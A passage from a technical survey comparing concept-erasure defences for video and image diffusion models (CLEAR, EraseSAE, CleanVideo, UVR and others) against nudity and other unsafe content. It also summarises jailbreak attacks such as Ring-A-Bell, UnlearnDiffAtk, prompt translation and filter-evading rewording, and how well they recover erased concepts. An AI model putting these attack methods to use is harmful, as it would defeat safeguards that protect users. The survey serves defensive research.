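Facchiano and colleagues also restrict the refusal vector to a smaller subspace, to separate the unsafe concept from harmless ones. They compute the subspace by subtracting a multiple of the variation among neutral prompts from the variation among the five differences. For pornography, the plain vector cut the rate from 44.7% to 18.0%, and the refined vector cut it to 13.4%.

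Oddly, the formula for the subspace subtracts the average difference, which is the refusal vector itself, before calculating the variation. If all five pairs gave the same difference, the variation would be zero even though the concept's direction would be as clear as possible. The best results also came from a subspace of 100 dimensions, but five centred differences span at most four, so the other directions must come from the neutral prompts or from treating each video token as a separate example. The refinement may still help in practice, but probably not for the reason given.

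The result may also depend on the model, since editing the weights with a refusal vector barely helped when Hong and colleagues tested it on Wan2.1-14B.

### Sparse autoencoders

The next two methods rely on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

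ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing.

Suppose a hidden state of two numbers has to represent a dog, a ball and a lawn, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is nonzero in all three directions, so changing it to remove the dog also disturbs the ball and the lawn. A sparse autoencoder with three features can represent each with its own feature, so in principle a developer can turn off only the dog's.

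### Choosing a block for each concept

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to study which depth is suitable for erasing each concept. Its method, CLEAR, works in the 24 blocks of the text encoder, so its block numbers cannot be compared with the layer numbers in REINS, which steers transformer layers halfway through the video model.

To measure how well a block separates a concept, CLEAR compares prompts that contain the concept with similar prompts that don't. A feature's shared weight is its activation on the prompts without the concept, divided by the largest such activation of any feature. Its specific weight is 1 minus its shared weight. This invented example has three features.

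| Feature | Activation without the concept | Activation with the concept | Shared weight | Specific weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the activations with the concept by each set of weights and adding them up gives a shared total $S_{\text{uni}}$ of 10.1 and a specific total $S_{\text{spe}}$ of 5.9. The block's penalty is

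$$L=\log\left(1+\frac{S_{\text{uni}}}{S_{\text{spe}}}\right)\approx 1.0$$

A lower penalty means better separation. CLEAR trains one autoencoder across all the blocks while adjusting a preference for each block, based on both this penalty and the reconstruction error. The search starts with equal preferences, gradually settles on a single block, and takes about two hours per concept. When a user submits a prompt, CLEAR calculates the specific part of the chosen block's activation and subtracts a multiple of it, normally ten times its value.

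Feature B in the example responds equally with and without the concept, yet it counts as 90% specific under this measure because another feature is much stronger. CLEAR may therefore also subtract a good deal of harmless meaning.

The search selected quite different blocks for three concepts on Wan2.2-5B. The table compares each with the best block from a coarse manual search and the block selected without the separation penalty. Each percentage is the share of frames that still showed the concept.

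| Concept | No erasure | CLEAR | Manual search | Without the separation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer dog | 23.6% | Block 2: 4.8% | Block 12: 0.0% | Block 15: 14.0% |
| Parachute | 89.6% | Block 6: 18.4% | Block 8: 15.8% | Block 13: 27.0% |
| Nudity | 67.3% | Block 18: 10.9% | Block 16: 4.2% | Block 14: 9.4% |

The separation penalty helped for the dog and the parachute. For nudity, it gave a slightly higher rate but better image quality. The manual search found a more effective block every time, though for nudity the images were clearly worse.

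Xie and colleagues suggest that ordinary objects belong in shallow blocks and complex, sensitive concepts in deep ones. Their appendix gives two counterexamples, "cassette player" and "chain saw", for which the search also chose block 18. Erasing the dog concept worked at both block 2 and block 12, so that result doesn't point to one correct depth either.

They also trained a linear classifier on each block to tell nudity prompts from matching harmless ones. Its error stayed around 4% to 4.5% in the first nine blocks, then fell to about 0.5% from block 18 onwards. This supports using a deep block for nudity, but the error levels off from there, so it doesn't identify a single best depth. The same test on the dog and the parachute would show whether those concepts separate earlier or whether separation improves with depth for all concepts.

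The choice of block involves a tradeoff between removing nudity and keeping the video faithful to the prompt. Erasing at blocks 2 to 16 left nudity in only 1.5% to 11.2% of frames, but the score for how well the video matched the prompt fell from 23.1 to between 5 and 11, so the videos had lost most of what the prompts asked for. Erasing at block 18 kept the score at 19.3 but left nudity in 32.9% of frames, which conflicts with the 11% the paper reports for that block elsewhere. The difference may come from a weaker subtraction, since lowering the multiple from ten to eight gave similar results, with nudity in 28.4% of frames and a score of 19.4. As in the layer sweep for REINS, the comparison used one strength at every depth, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the block from the size of the change.

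Across the main tests on two models, CLEAR left the concept in the fewest frames.

| Defence | Wan2.2-5B: ten objects | Wan2.2-5B: nudity | CogVideoX-2B: ten objects | CogVideoX-2B: nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 67.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| Negative prompt | 54.3% | 55.5% | 26.9% | 42.8% |
| SAFREE | 28.1% | 48.7% | 14.6% | 35.2% |
| T2VUnlearning | 24.5% | 18.6% | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| VideoEraser | – | – | – | 19.2% |
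| CLEAR | 12.8% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 14.6% |

CLEAR and T2VUnlearning erase objects from CogVideoX-2B about equally well, but CLEAR reduced image quality less, from 0.55 to 0.47, compared with 0.39 for T2VUnlearning. For nudity on Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR had the lower rate but reduced agreement with the prompt more, from 0.231 to 0.175, compared with 0.217 for T2VUnlearning.

It is also unclear whether CLEAR needs the autoencoder. On Wan2.2-5B, a plain steering vector, the average difference between prompts with and without nudity, left nudity in 24.5% of frames, with a prompt match of 0.199. CLEAR at its weaker setting left nudity in 28.4% of frames, with a prompt match of 0.194. The simpler method removed slightly more nudity while the videos matched the prompt about equally well.

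### EraseSAE: a scene branch and a concept branch

*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a sparse autoencoder inside the video transformer, where the features have positions in the picture. The autoencoder uses convolutions, so a feature at one position also depends on neighbouring positions, whereas an ordinary autoencoder would process each token separately. The convolutions process each frame separately, and a training penalty keeps the scene features steady from one frame to the next.

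The autoencoder has two branches. The context branch represents the background, lighting and layout, and the concept branch represents what the developer wants to erase. To train them, Wang and colleagues convert the model's attention to the concept's words into a mask. The context branch learns to reconstruct everything outside the mask and to output almost nothing inside it, so the concept branch has to supply what is missing. When there are several target concepts, each has its own features, and a penalty discourages those features from responding to other concepts or to the background.

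Each of these training terms helped on HunyuanVideo. Trained with only the context term, the full erasure method left nudity in 24.5% of frames. Adding the concept term lowered this to 10.2%, and adding the penalty on stray responses lowered it to 8.1%. Adding the term that keeps scene features steady between frames lowered it to 7.1% and raised SSIM, which measures similarity to the original video, from 47.4 to 65.7 out of 100.

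Wen and colleagues found that HunyuanVideo concentrates its attention to text on the prompt's opening marker, so the masks may be a weak point. But the results suggest that the attention maps still carry enough information about position to train the branches.

### Scoring features against their strongest rival

A feature that responds to nudity might also respond to beaches or to people in general. EraseSAE therefore compares each feature's average activation on the target concept, $\mu_c$, with its highest average on any rival, $\mu_{\text{base}}$. The rivals are the background and all the other target concepts. The score is

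$$S=\mu_c\,\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\mu_c}{\mu_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

The table uses invented activations.

| Feature | On the target | On the strongest rival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Feature A scores highest because it is both strong and selective. Feature B is stronger but responds almost as much to a rival, while feature C is very selective but weak. EraseSAE also discards features that respond to too few examples of the concept. Its scoring avoids CLEAR's problem with weak shared features because it compares each feature's response to the concept with that same feature's response to the rivals.

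In tests with five celebrities, an average of 76% of a selected feature's activation across the five came from its own celebrity, compared with 37% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. An unselective feature would score 20%. The selection is less strict when nudity is the only target, because nudity is then compared only with the background, and a feature that responds to bare arms, or to people in general, could be selected. Adding swimwear and clothed people to the comparison would make the selection stricter.

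### Masks that follow the concept

During generation, EraseSAE makes a new mask at every denoising step in a chosen interval. It combines two maps, one showing where the concept features are active and the other showing where the context branch is inactive, which should be the foreground. The method rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1, multiplies them and applies a threshold. The mask can follow a person walking across the picture from frame to frame, and it can also change as the figure takes shape during denoising.

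Rescaling raises the highest value in any uneven map to 1, even if the concept is absent and the activations are tiny. A harmless video could therefore still get a mask, depending on the threshold. The effect on harmless prompts was modest in the tests, where the object class score fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on HunyuanVideo and from 79.9 to 77.8 on CogVideoX-5B.

EraseSAE then changes the guidance inside the mask $M_t$:

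$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-s\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{safe}}\big)\,M_t$$

$\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ is the noise prediction with the user's prompt, and $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ is the prediction with a safe alternative. If these are 1.2 and 1.0 and the strength $s$ is 1, the result is 1.0 inside the mask and 1.2 outside it. A strength of 2 gives 0.8 inside the mask, which is past the safe prediction. In effect, the model follows a safer prompt for part of the picture and the user's prompt for the rest.

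The extra prediction nearly doubles HunyuanVideo's generation time, from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds per frame. CogVideoX takes about as long as before.

### Locating a concept is easier than removing it

An obvious use of concept features is to subtract them. Wang and colleagues tried this on HunyuanVideo with their ordinary nudity prompts.

| Use of the features | Frames with nudity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
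| No erasure | 68.13% | – |
| Subtract the concept features | 51.30% | 62.3 |
| Set all activations inside the mask to zero | 6.56% | 53.5 |
| Use the mask for local guidance | 7.13% | 65.7 |

Subtraction removed only a quarter of the nudity, while guidance with masks from the same kind of features removed about 90%. The features therefore work much better for finding the concept than subtracting them does for suppressing it. One reason may be that other features and layers also carry the concept, so later blocks can restore it from the text and from neighbouring video tokens. Cao, Ding and colleagues found something similar with the streaming model. After they subtracted a harmful direction, the detector no longer flagged harm, but most of the harmful footage remained.

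Zeroing everything inside the mask erased slightly more nudity but damaged the scene. Local guidance works better because it steers the model toward different content in the masked area.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the success comes from the autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder left nudity in 12.8% of frames, so a simpler way of finding features achieves most of the reduction. Wang and colleagues could also test local guidance with the original attention masks and no autoencoder. If that worked almost as well, the autoencoder would add little for nudity, though it would probably still help distinguish one celebrity from another. On HunyuanVideo, EraseSAE cut recognition of the erased celebrity from 67.1% to 19.2%, while the other four celebrities remained recognisable in 61.5% of their videos.

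### Ring-A-Bell prompts on HunyuanVideo

Ring-A-Bell, an attack published in 2024, produces prompts meant to recover erased concepts from image generators. Wang and colleagues used three sets of its nudity prompts, labelled K16, K38 and K77 after the prompt length in tokens. The table gives the percentage of HunyuanVideo frames that contain nudity.

| Defence | Ordinary nudity prompts | K16 | K38 | K77 |
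|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.13 | 21.97 | 30.53 | 23.55 |
| Negative prompt | 57.25 | 22.37 | 29.34 | 31.97 |
| SAFREE | 46.38 | 36.05 | 31.71 | 19.74 |
| T2VUnlearning | 10.89 | 5.13 | 7.82 | 9.95 |
| EraseSAE | 7.13 | 4.47 | 6.84 | 5.13 |

SAFREE raised the rate on the K16 prompts from 22% to 36%. It made almost no difference on K38 and helped slightly on K77. Most of the adversarial rates correspond to whole numbers of frames out of 760, which would fit 95 prompts with eight scored frames each. If so, the increase on K16 is equivalent to about 13 more videos with nudity in every scored frame. Chance could produce an increase this large, but it isn't the most likely explanation.

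Negative prompts also backfired in some cases, raising the K38 rate on CogVideoX-5B from 20% to 34% and the K77 rate from 29% to 38%. Both defences change how the model responds to the text, and an adversarial prompt is already unusual text. Moving its vectors might make it easier for the video model to interpret rather than less harmful. This explanation fits Ye and colleagues' observation that SAFREE sometimes put people into videos of objects, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

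Without a defence (first row), the adversarial prompts produced far less nudity than the ordinary ones, perhaps because they were made for image generators with different text encoders. The low rates in the last row are therefore partly due to a weak attack. EraseSAE removed 90% of the nudity from ordinary prompts but only 78% to 80% from the Ring-A-Bell prompts, even though the final rates were lower for the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

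CLEAR's advantage also shrank on Ring-A-Bell. It lowered the share of frames with nudity from 69.6% to 25.6% on Wan2.2-5B, but only from 31.8% to 22.2% on CogVideoX-2B. The CogVideoX-2B reduction was less than a third, compared with about three quarters on ordinary prompts.

### CleanVideo and its three gates

CleanVideo, the method from Liao and colleagues, inserts small modules into the transformer blocks. Each module changes the hidden state $h$ along only 4 to 12 fixed directions:

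$$h'=h+R^{\top}\big(g\odot(Ah+b-Rh)\big)$$

$Rh$ is the hidden state's current position along those directions, and $Ah+b$ is a safer position that the module learned from pairs such as "naked" and "clothed". The gate $g$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each token's hidden state moves along each direction.

The gate is the product of three numbers, one each for the video token, the denoising step and the prompt. With values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the module makes 65% of the full change. If a harmless prompt has a value of 0.05 and the other two values stay the same, the change drops to 3.6%. Liao and colleagues report that the combined gate stayed below 0.035 for harmless prompts.

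Removing the whole gate raised HunyuanVideo's nudity rate on SafeSora prompts from 7.5% to 14.2%. The tests of the gate's separate parts are harder to interpret. Liao and colleagues disabled each part by fixing its value at 0.5, which also limits the gate to half strength. The nudity rate then rose slightly, to at most 9.8%, but this might be because the gate was weaker rather than because it lost that part's information.

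They also plot the prompt's part of the gate over 50 denoising steps, and it rises until about step 15. Their formula implies that it should stay constant, because it depends only on the prompt. The software may instead use text vectors that change inside the model, which would explain the rise, but the plot is still uncertain evidence about when each signal matters.

### Why the papers' rates differ

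Three teams tested HunyuanVideo with Ring-A-Bell prompts and got very different results.

| Paper's authors | No defence | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning | Best method in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 69.9% | 50.5% | 20.7% | T2VUnlearning: 20.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 22.0% to 30.5% | 19.7% to 36.1% | 5.1% to 10.0% | EraseSAE: 4.5% to 6.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 61.6% | 55.3% | 37.3% | CleanVideo: 7.9% |

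Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report the share of frames in which NudeNet finds nudity, while Liao and colleagues report the share of videos with at least one such frame. For the same videos and labels, the second figure can't be lower than the first. CleanVideo's 7.9% therefore reflects a stricter measure than the same percentage would for EraseSAE.

But the rule can't explain everything, since Ye and colleagues count frames and still report the highest undefended rate. They accept any nudity-related label from NudeNet. Liao and colleagues accept only four labels for exposed body parts, and only with a confidence above 0.6. Clip length also varies, from 17 to 49 frames.

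The prompts probably differ as well. Ye and colleagues describe theirs as short, stylised prompts for explicit artwork, Liao and colleagues describe euphemisms and metaphors, and Wang and colleagues use the three sets with different lengths. On CogVideoX-2B, the undefended rates from Ye's, Liao's and Xie's teams are all between 30% and 33%. On the larger CogVideoX-5B, Wang and colleagues report rates of 14% to 29%, well below the 40% to 43% from Ye's and Liao's teams. The different prompt sets are the most plausible reason for Wang and colleagues' lower rates.

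The papers may not even have tested the same implementation of SAFREE. SAFREE had a version for CogVideoX, but Ye and colleagues had to adapt it to HunyuanVideo themselves. Liao and colleagues describe SAFREE as changing attention, while the other papers describe it as projecting text vectors. These differences could help explain why SAFREE lowered the rate in two papers and raised it for one prompt set in the third.

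Relative reductions aren't comparable across papers either. T2VUnlearning removed about 70% of the nudity by Ye and colleagues' count, 58% to 77% by Wang and colleagues', and 39% by Liao and colleagues'. Leaving nudity in only a few frames of many clips would produce such a gap. T2VUnlearning outperforms SAFREE in all three papers, and this ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages. Ranking EraseSAE and CleanVideo fairly would require running both on the same prompts and counting the results in the same way.

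### Attacks adapted to the defence

The Ring-A-Bell prompts are a fixed set that predates these video defences, so they are not adapted to any of them. They test whether an erasure still works when the wording is unfamiliar, but a determined attacker would search for wording that defeats the particular defence.

Liao and colleagues ran two attacks closer to this threat, both with white-box access to the defended CogVideoX-2B. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for prompts that recover an erased concept, and Concept Inversion exploits the model's internal directions for the concept. The last two columns give the percentage of unsafe videos over 100 prompts, chosen because they had produced a lot of nudity on the original model.

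| Defence | Fixed Ring-A-Bell prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 47 | 61 |
| Negative prompt | 29.7 | 48 | 59 |
| SAFREE | 14.8 | 38 | 47 |
| VideoEraser | 9.6 | 31 | 42 |
| T2VUnlearning | 5.8 | 27 | 33 |
| CleanVideo | 3.5 | 22 | 28 |

CleanVideo cut the undefended rate by about 90% on the fixed prompts, but only by a little over half under either adapted attack. T2VUnlearning's reduction fell from 82% to about 45%. The concept is evidently still in the model after erasure, and an attacker who can measure the model's response can often recover it.

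The fixed and adapted attacks used different prompts, which may explain some of this gap. Running the same 100 prompts with each defence before the attack would show how much the search adds. The undefended rates are also puzzling. Prompts selected for producing nudity should yield more than 47% unsafe videos on the same model, unless the attack made some of them less effective or new starting noise changed the result.

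CleanVideo's lead over T2VUnlearning is only five videos out of 100 for each attack, which could easily be chance. Its lead over SAFREE is larger and more convincing. Both attacks were designed for image generators, so an attack built for video might succeed more often.

An attacker with the model's files has the easier option of removing the CleanVideo module from the code, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. An edit written into the weights, such as the refusal vector, is harder to remove. Facchiano and colleagues describe this change as irreversible, but that applies only to the edited copy, since anyone can still download the original Open-Sora weights. Even in the edited copy, further training might restore the concept.

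## Comparison with image generators

Many of the attacks and defences described so far were first developed on image generators, which take much less compute to study. That earlier work is useful for video only if the same attacks succeed on video models and affect similar parts of the networks.

### An image attack that barely spoils a video

QueryFreeAdv, an attack on Stable Diffusion, adds five characters to a prompt to move its text vectors away from the original prompt's. It needs only the text encoder, so the attacker doesn't have to generate any images. Li and colleagues applied it to each video model's own text encoder and tried three search methods. The table gives the largest drop from any of the three, on the same scores they used for T2VAttack.

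| Model | Text encoder | Drop in semantic score | Drop in motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 2.4 | −1.4 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 0.8 | −1.4 |

On Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo, every version of the attack increased the motion it was supposed to suppress, by up to 4.3 points.

On ModelScope, the attack moved the text vectors an average cosine distance of 0.14 to 0.26 from the original prompt, depending on the search method. T2VAttack's inserted words moved them a similar distance (0.21) but lowered the semantic score by 25.1 points. Within each version of QueryFreeAdv, this distance had almost no rank correlation with the damage (0.08, 0.01 and 0.01). Li and colleagues conclude that a change in the text encoder's output does not predict what happens to the video.

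I accept that conclusion for this attack, but not yet as a difference between images and video. The experiment includes no image generator, so the correlation might be just as low there. ModelScope would be a good model to compare with Stable Diffusion because it was developed from it. Its text encoder also computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it, so characters added at the end don't change the vectors of the earlier words. The embedding of the whole prompt can therefore change a lot while the video model still receives the same vectors for the original words.

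T2VAttack also had many more chances to find a bad video, because it generated 64 videos per prompt and kept the worst, whereas QueryFreeAdv used no videos to choose its prompt endings. Generating 64 videos from different QueryFreeAdv endings and keeping the worst would show how much of the gap comes from selection.

### Image jailbreaks on video models

Ma and colleagues tested two ways of disguising unsafe prompts on video models that also take a starting image. They translated the prompts into Chinese, and they used Ring-A-Bell, which searches for a prompt whose text vector matches the original prompt's vector plus a direction for the unsafe concept. Each cell gives the unsafety score followed by the quality score, which measures how well the video matches the prompt.

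| Category and model | Original | Chinese | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, I2VGen-XL | 37.2 / 51.9 | 28.8 / 46.3 | 31.3 / 46.9 |
| Self-harm, CogVideoX | 70.8 / 70.0 | 32.0 / 60.6 | 40.5 / 66.3 |
| Self-harm, Open-Sora-Plan | 36.4 / 65.6 | 37.7 / 67.5 | 34.4 / 60.0 |
| Misinformation, I2VGen-XL | 9.2 / 35.0 | 1.1 / 24.4 | 12.0 / 36.3 |
| Misinformation, CogVideoX | 30.6 / 53.8 | 1.3 / 21.3 | 15.9 / 28.8 |
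| Misinformation, Open-Sora-Plan | 20.6 / 51.3 | 16.4 / 28.8 | 13.6 / 40.0 |

Unsafety fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. It rose slightly in the other two, which were also the only two in which quality rose. This fits Ma and colleagues' explanation that the models often failed to understand the altered prompts.

The disguises helped prompts get past a text filter, which caught 35% of the original self-harm prompts but only 9% of the translations and 13% of the Ring-A-Bell versions. Whether this outweighs the loss of meaning depends on the model. Suppose a blocked prompt counts as zero and the filter blocks prompts regardless of how harmful their videos would be. On CogVideoX, the attacker would then do better with the original wording, which would average 46, than with the translation, which would average 29. On Open-Sora-Plan, translation would raise the average from 24 to 34. These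 are rough estimates because each category has only about 40 prompts.

Ring-A-Bell is much more effective on the older image generators. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports nudity in 87% to 98% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the K16, K38 and K77 prompt sets. In the EraseSAE tests, sets with the same names produced nudity in 22% to 31% of HunyuanVideo's frames, far below the rate for ordinary prompts. In the CLEAR tests on Wan2.2-5B, however, Ring-A-Bell prompts were about as effective as ordinary ones.

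### A weak attack can have a high success rate

In the tests of SafeCA on a video model, the undisguised benchmark prompts already succeeded 54% of the time, so the 57% and 61% success rates of adapted SneakyPrompt and AutoDAN prompts may not contradict these results.

An attack with little influence on the video can fail as a degradation attack yet appear to succeed as a jailbreak. QueryFreeAdv had to change what the model generated, whereas a jailbreak only has to keep the unsafe meaning and get past any filter. For example, an attack with no effect on the video would not lower the semantic score on harmless prompts, but it would have a 54% success rate as a jailbreak on unsafe prompts that already work 54% of the time.

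The attacks also optimise different things. QueryFreeAdv maximises a distance between text vectors, in no particular direction. Ring-A-Bell moves the text towards a chosen concept, which should help only if the video model's encoder represents that concept in a similar way. SneakyPrompt searches for wording that gets past a filter. T2VAttack scores the finished video, so it is the only one that directly measures the intended damage, but this requires generating dozens of videos.

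When an image jailbreak is used on a video model, its success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for the same requests in plain wording. The REINS tests with MMA-Diffusion prompts did not include this comparison.

### Steering an image transformer at three positions

Researchers have also examined the internals of image generators, often with more data than in the video studies. Xue and colleagues compared steering at three positions in FLUX.1 Dev. The model's first 19 blocks keep separate parameters for text and image ("double-stream" blocks), and the remaining 38 process both as one sequence ("single-stream" blocks).

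In one study, researchers wrote a safe version of each harmful prompt with as few changes as possible and subtracted one version's activations from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences for six of the seven harm categories in I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts. To adapt it to the seventh category, sexual content, they froze the features and retrained only the decoder on a few examples. During generation, they moved the activation part of the way towards the autoencoder's reconstruction.

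They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it.

| Steering position | Unsafe images, sexual prompts | Unsafe images, all prompts | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Text encoder | 12.9% | 20.5% | 56.0% |
| Double-stream block 18 | 11.8% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Single-stream block 37 | 14.7% | 24.4% | 60.1% |

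Steering at block 18 transferred best to sexual content and gave the lowest overall rate. But the last column gets worse at every position, though only slightly for block 18. Steering made unsafe images rarer but didn't reduce the number of prompts that could produce one, so a user who generated ten images would have succeeded at least as often as before.

Block 18's advantage over the text encoder is also uncertain. Steering at the text encoder left the images closer to the reference set, with an FID of 1.4 compared with 6.4 for block 18, so stronger steering there may have been possible. When Xue and colleagues used violence as the new category instead, the two positions were nearly tied, at 17.7% for the text encoder and 17.9% for block 18.

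Another problem with the method as described is that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct differences between activations but receives a whole activation during generation. A poor reconstruction could reduce unsafe content just by disturbing the model. Random changes of the same size to the activations would be a useful control.

The complete system, SafeDIG, adds a routing step that chooses where and how to steer, and it cut the share of unsafe images to 11.5%. Even without the adapted autoencoder, routing gave 16.9%, which is better than steering at the best fixed position. An appendix mentions a rule that allows, "detoxes" or drops prompts according to their similarity to unsafe concepts. If the routing experiments used that rule, part of the improvement comes from filtering prompts rather than from finding a better layer.

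### When the prompt reaches the picture

In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured attention between text and image tokens in FLUX.1, averaged over ten prompts. In double-stream blocks, tokens mostly attended to tokens of the same type. In single-stream blocks, image tokens attended much more to text tokens, mainly in the first three denoising steps. After that, attention between image tokens dominated.

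Attention to text changes similarly over time in CogVideoX-2B, where its share of the total falls after the early steps. The numbers aren't directly comparable because Yang and colleagues average attention over pairs of tokens. An image has far more tokens than its prompt, so a high average for text can still mean a small share of the total. Their measurement shows how much attention goes to the text regardless of its content, although they describe it as tracing "unsafe" information.

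The division between blocks is harder to reconcile with Xue and colleagues' results. Steering worked better just before the single-stream blocks, which is surprising if most of the exchange between text and image happens in those blocks. This may be because a change at block 18 affects everything the later blocks do with the text. Attention and steering measure different things, as the video experiments with removed attention heads also suggest.

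The Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), a defence by Yang and colleagues, starts from two example images of the unwanted concept. It saves the attention outputs for the unsafe parts of these images and compares them with each patch of a new image during generation. Where the similarity is high, it reduces attention to the text, strengthens attention to safe parts of the image and, in the early steps, adds noise.

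UVR cut the number of images with nudity from 207 to 40 on 854 I2P prompts, and from 449 to 97 on 1,039 adversarial prompts. The best competing method, a fine-tuned model called ESD, left 193 on the adversarial set. UVR's headline erasure rate of 91% is the share of adversarial prompts that produced no nudity. The undefended model already scores 57% on that measure, so UVR's effect is clearer from the number of images with nudity, which fell by 78% on the adversarial set.

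Noise appears to be the main reason the method works. In the ablation, removing it left the nudity rate on adversarial prompts at 39.4%, compared with 9.3% for the full method and 43.2% with no defence. Restricting attention alone had little effect in text-to-image generation. It mattered more in image editing, where the model draws on an unsafe reference picture for most of the denoising steps. UVR also multiplies attention scores by a factor below one, so it shares SafeCA's weakness of raising negative scores towards zero.

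### Correcting each attention head

In *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026) tried to make an image generator safe without changing its weights. They used FLUX.1-dev with an add-on trained to generate explicit images.

The method first fits a sparse logistic regression for every attention head, using labelled examples, to learn which attention patterns go with unsafe images. At each denoising step, it records the model's attention and adjusts it in five small updates that lower the predicted unsafety while keeping the attention close to a safe reference. The network then runs again with the corrected attention. The updates mostly change the heads with strongly unsafe patterns.

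| Prompts | Measure | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Images with nudity (detector) | 56.3% | 39.6% |
| I2P | Unsafe images (vision-language model) | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | Images with nudity (detector) | 81.5% | 70.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | Unsafe images (vision-language model) | 60.0% | 48.0% |

The correction helped by every measure, and images matched their prompts slightly better. However, the two judges gave very different results on I2P, so the size of the remaining problem depends on which judge is right. Most images generated from the adversarial prompts still contained nudity.

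The safe reference comes from "the base model". If this means FLUX.1 without the add-on, removing the add-on would completely restore the behaviour that the method only partly restores, so the plain base model would be an important comparison. Anyone who deliberately installs such an add-on can also leave out the correction, so the method is mainly useful to a company that hosts other people's add-ons.

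Azam and colleagues show attention maps from blocks 5, 11 and 18 in which attention focuses increasingly on unsafe words. However, their correction acts on heads throughout the network, and they don't compare depths. The study supports the idea that individual heads carry recognisable signs of unsafe content, but not that the middle of the network is the best place to intervene.

### Finding a concept in the weights

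The other image studies have to run the model to see what it does with a concept. Bae and colleagues found a way to read much of this from the weights of Stable Diffusion, a U-Net with separate cross-attention layers.

In cross-attention, two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, decide what a word contributes once part of the image attends to it. Their product stays the same at every denoising step, and a singular value decomposition splits it into simple components:

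$$W_VW_O=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component looks for a direction $u_i$ in the text, multiplies its strength by $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $v_i$ in the image's hidden state. To find the components for a concept, Bae and colleagues compare the average text vector $c$ of prompts with and without it:

$$\Delta_i=\sigma_i\,\big(c_{\text{with}}\cdot u_i-c_{\text{without}}\cdot u_i\big)$$

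For example, a component with $\sigma=2$ whose text strength rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a score of 1.0, while one with $\sigma=5$ whose text strength rises from 0.40 to 0.42 has a score of 0.1. The first is more relevant to the concept, even though the second affects images more in general. The actual components for artistic styles had both large and small singular values.

Bae and colleagues then removed the top 20% of components for nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

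| Prompts | Original model | Components removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, K16 | 97.9% | 41.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell, K38 | 94.7% | 35.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell, K77 | 87.4% | 30.5% |
| I2P | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 68.1% | 17.6% |
| P4D | 69.8% | 18.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 50.7% | 8.5% |

The same components evidently matter for both openly unsafe and adversarial wording. The words closest to their text directions were mostly explicit terms for nudity, so the result is unusually easy to interpret. As a defence, the method ranks in the middle of those compared. Safe Latent Diffusion, an older guidance method, left only 6% to 19% on Ring-A-Bell at its "Strong" setting.

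A fifth of all components is a lot to remove for one concept. The model generated complete human figures when Bae and colleagues kept only the nudity components, and some scenes had no people when they removed those components. The selection therefore contains information about people as well as nudity. Removing more than 30% of all components could damage images in general.

### What carries over to video

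Researchers have detected unsafe content from the internals of both image and video generators, even when the prompt's wording was indirect. Across these studies, they used hidden states, attention heads and fixed weights. In both kinds of model, the prompt also seems to have the most influence early in denoising.

The evidence on where to intervene is less precise. Steering in late blocks worked poorly both in the REINS tests and in FLUX.1. But REINS steered halfway through each video model, while Xue and colleagues' best position was only a third of the way through FLUX.1, and they tested just one block in each part of the model. Avoiding the final blocks seems sound for both kinds of generator, but a more exact rule would require testing many blocks at several steering strengths.

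Videos have motion, which single images lack. QueryFreeAdv affected motion unpredictably, and none of the image defences had to preserve it. UVR could find a naked body in each frame of a video, but its saved patches come from still images, so there may be no unsafe patch to match if the harm lies in the order of events.

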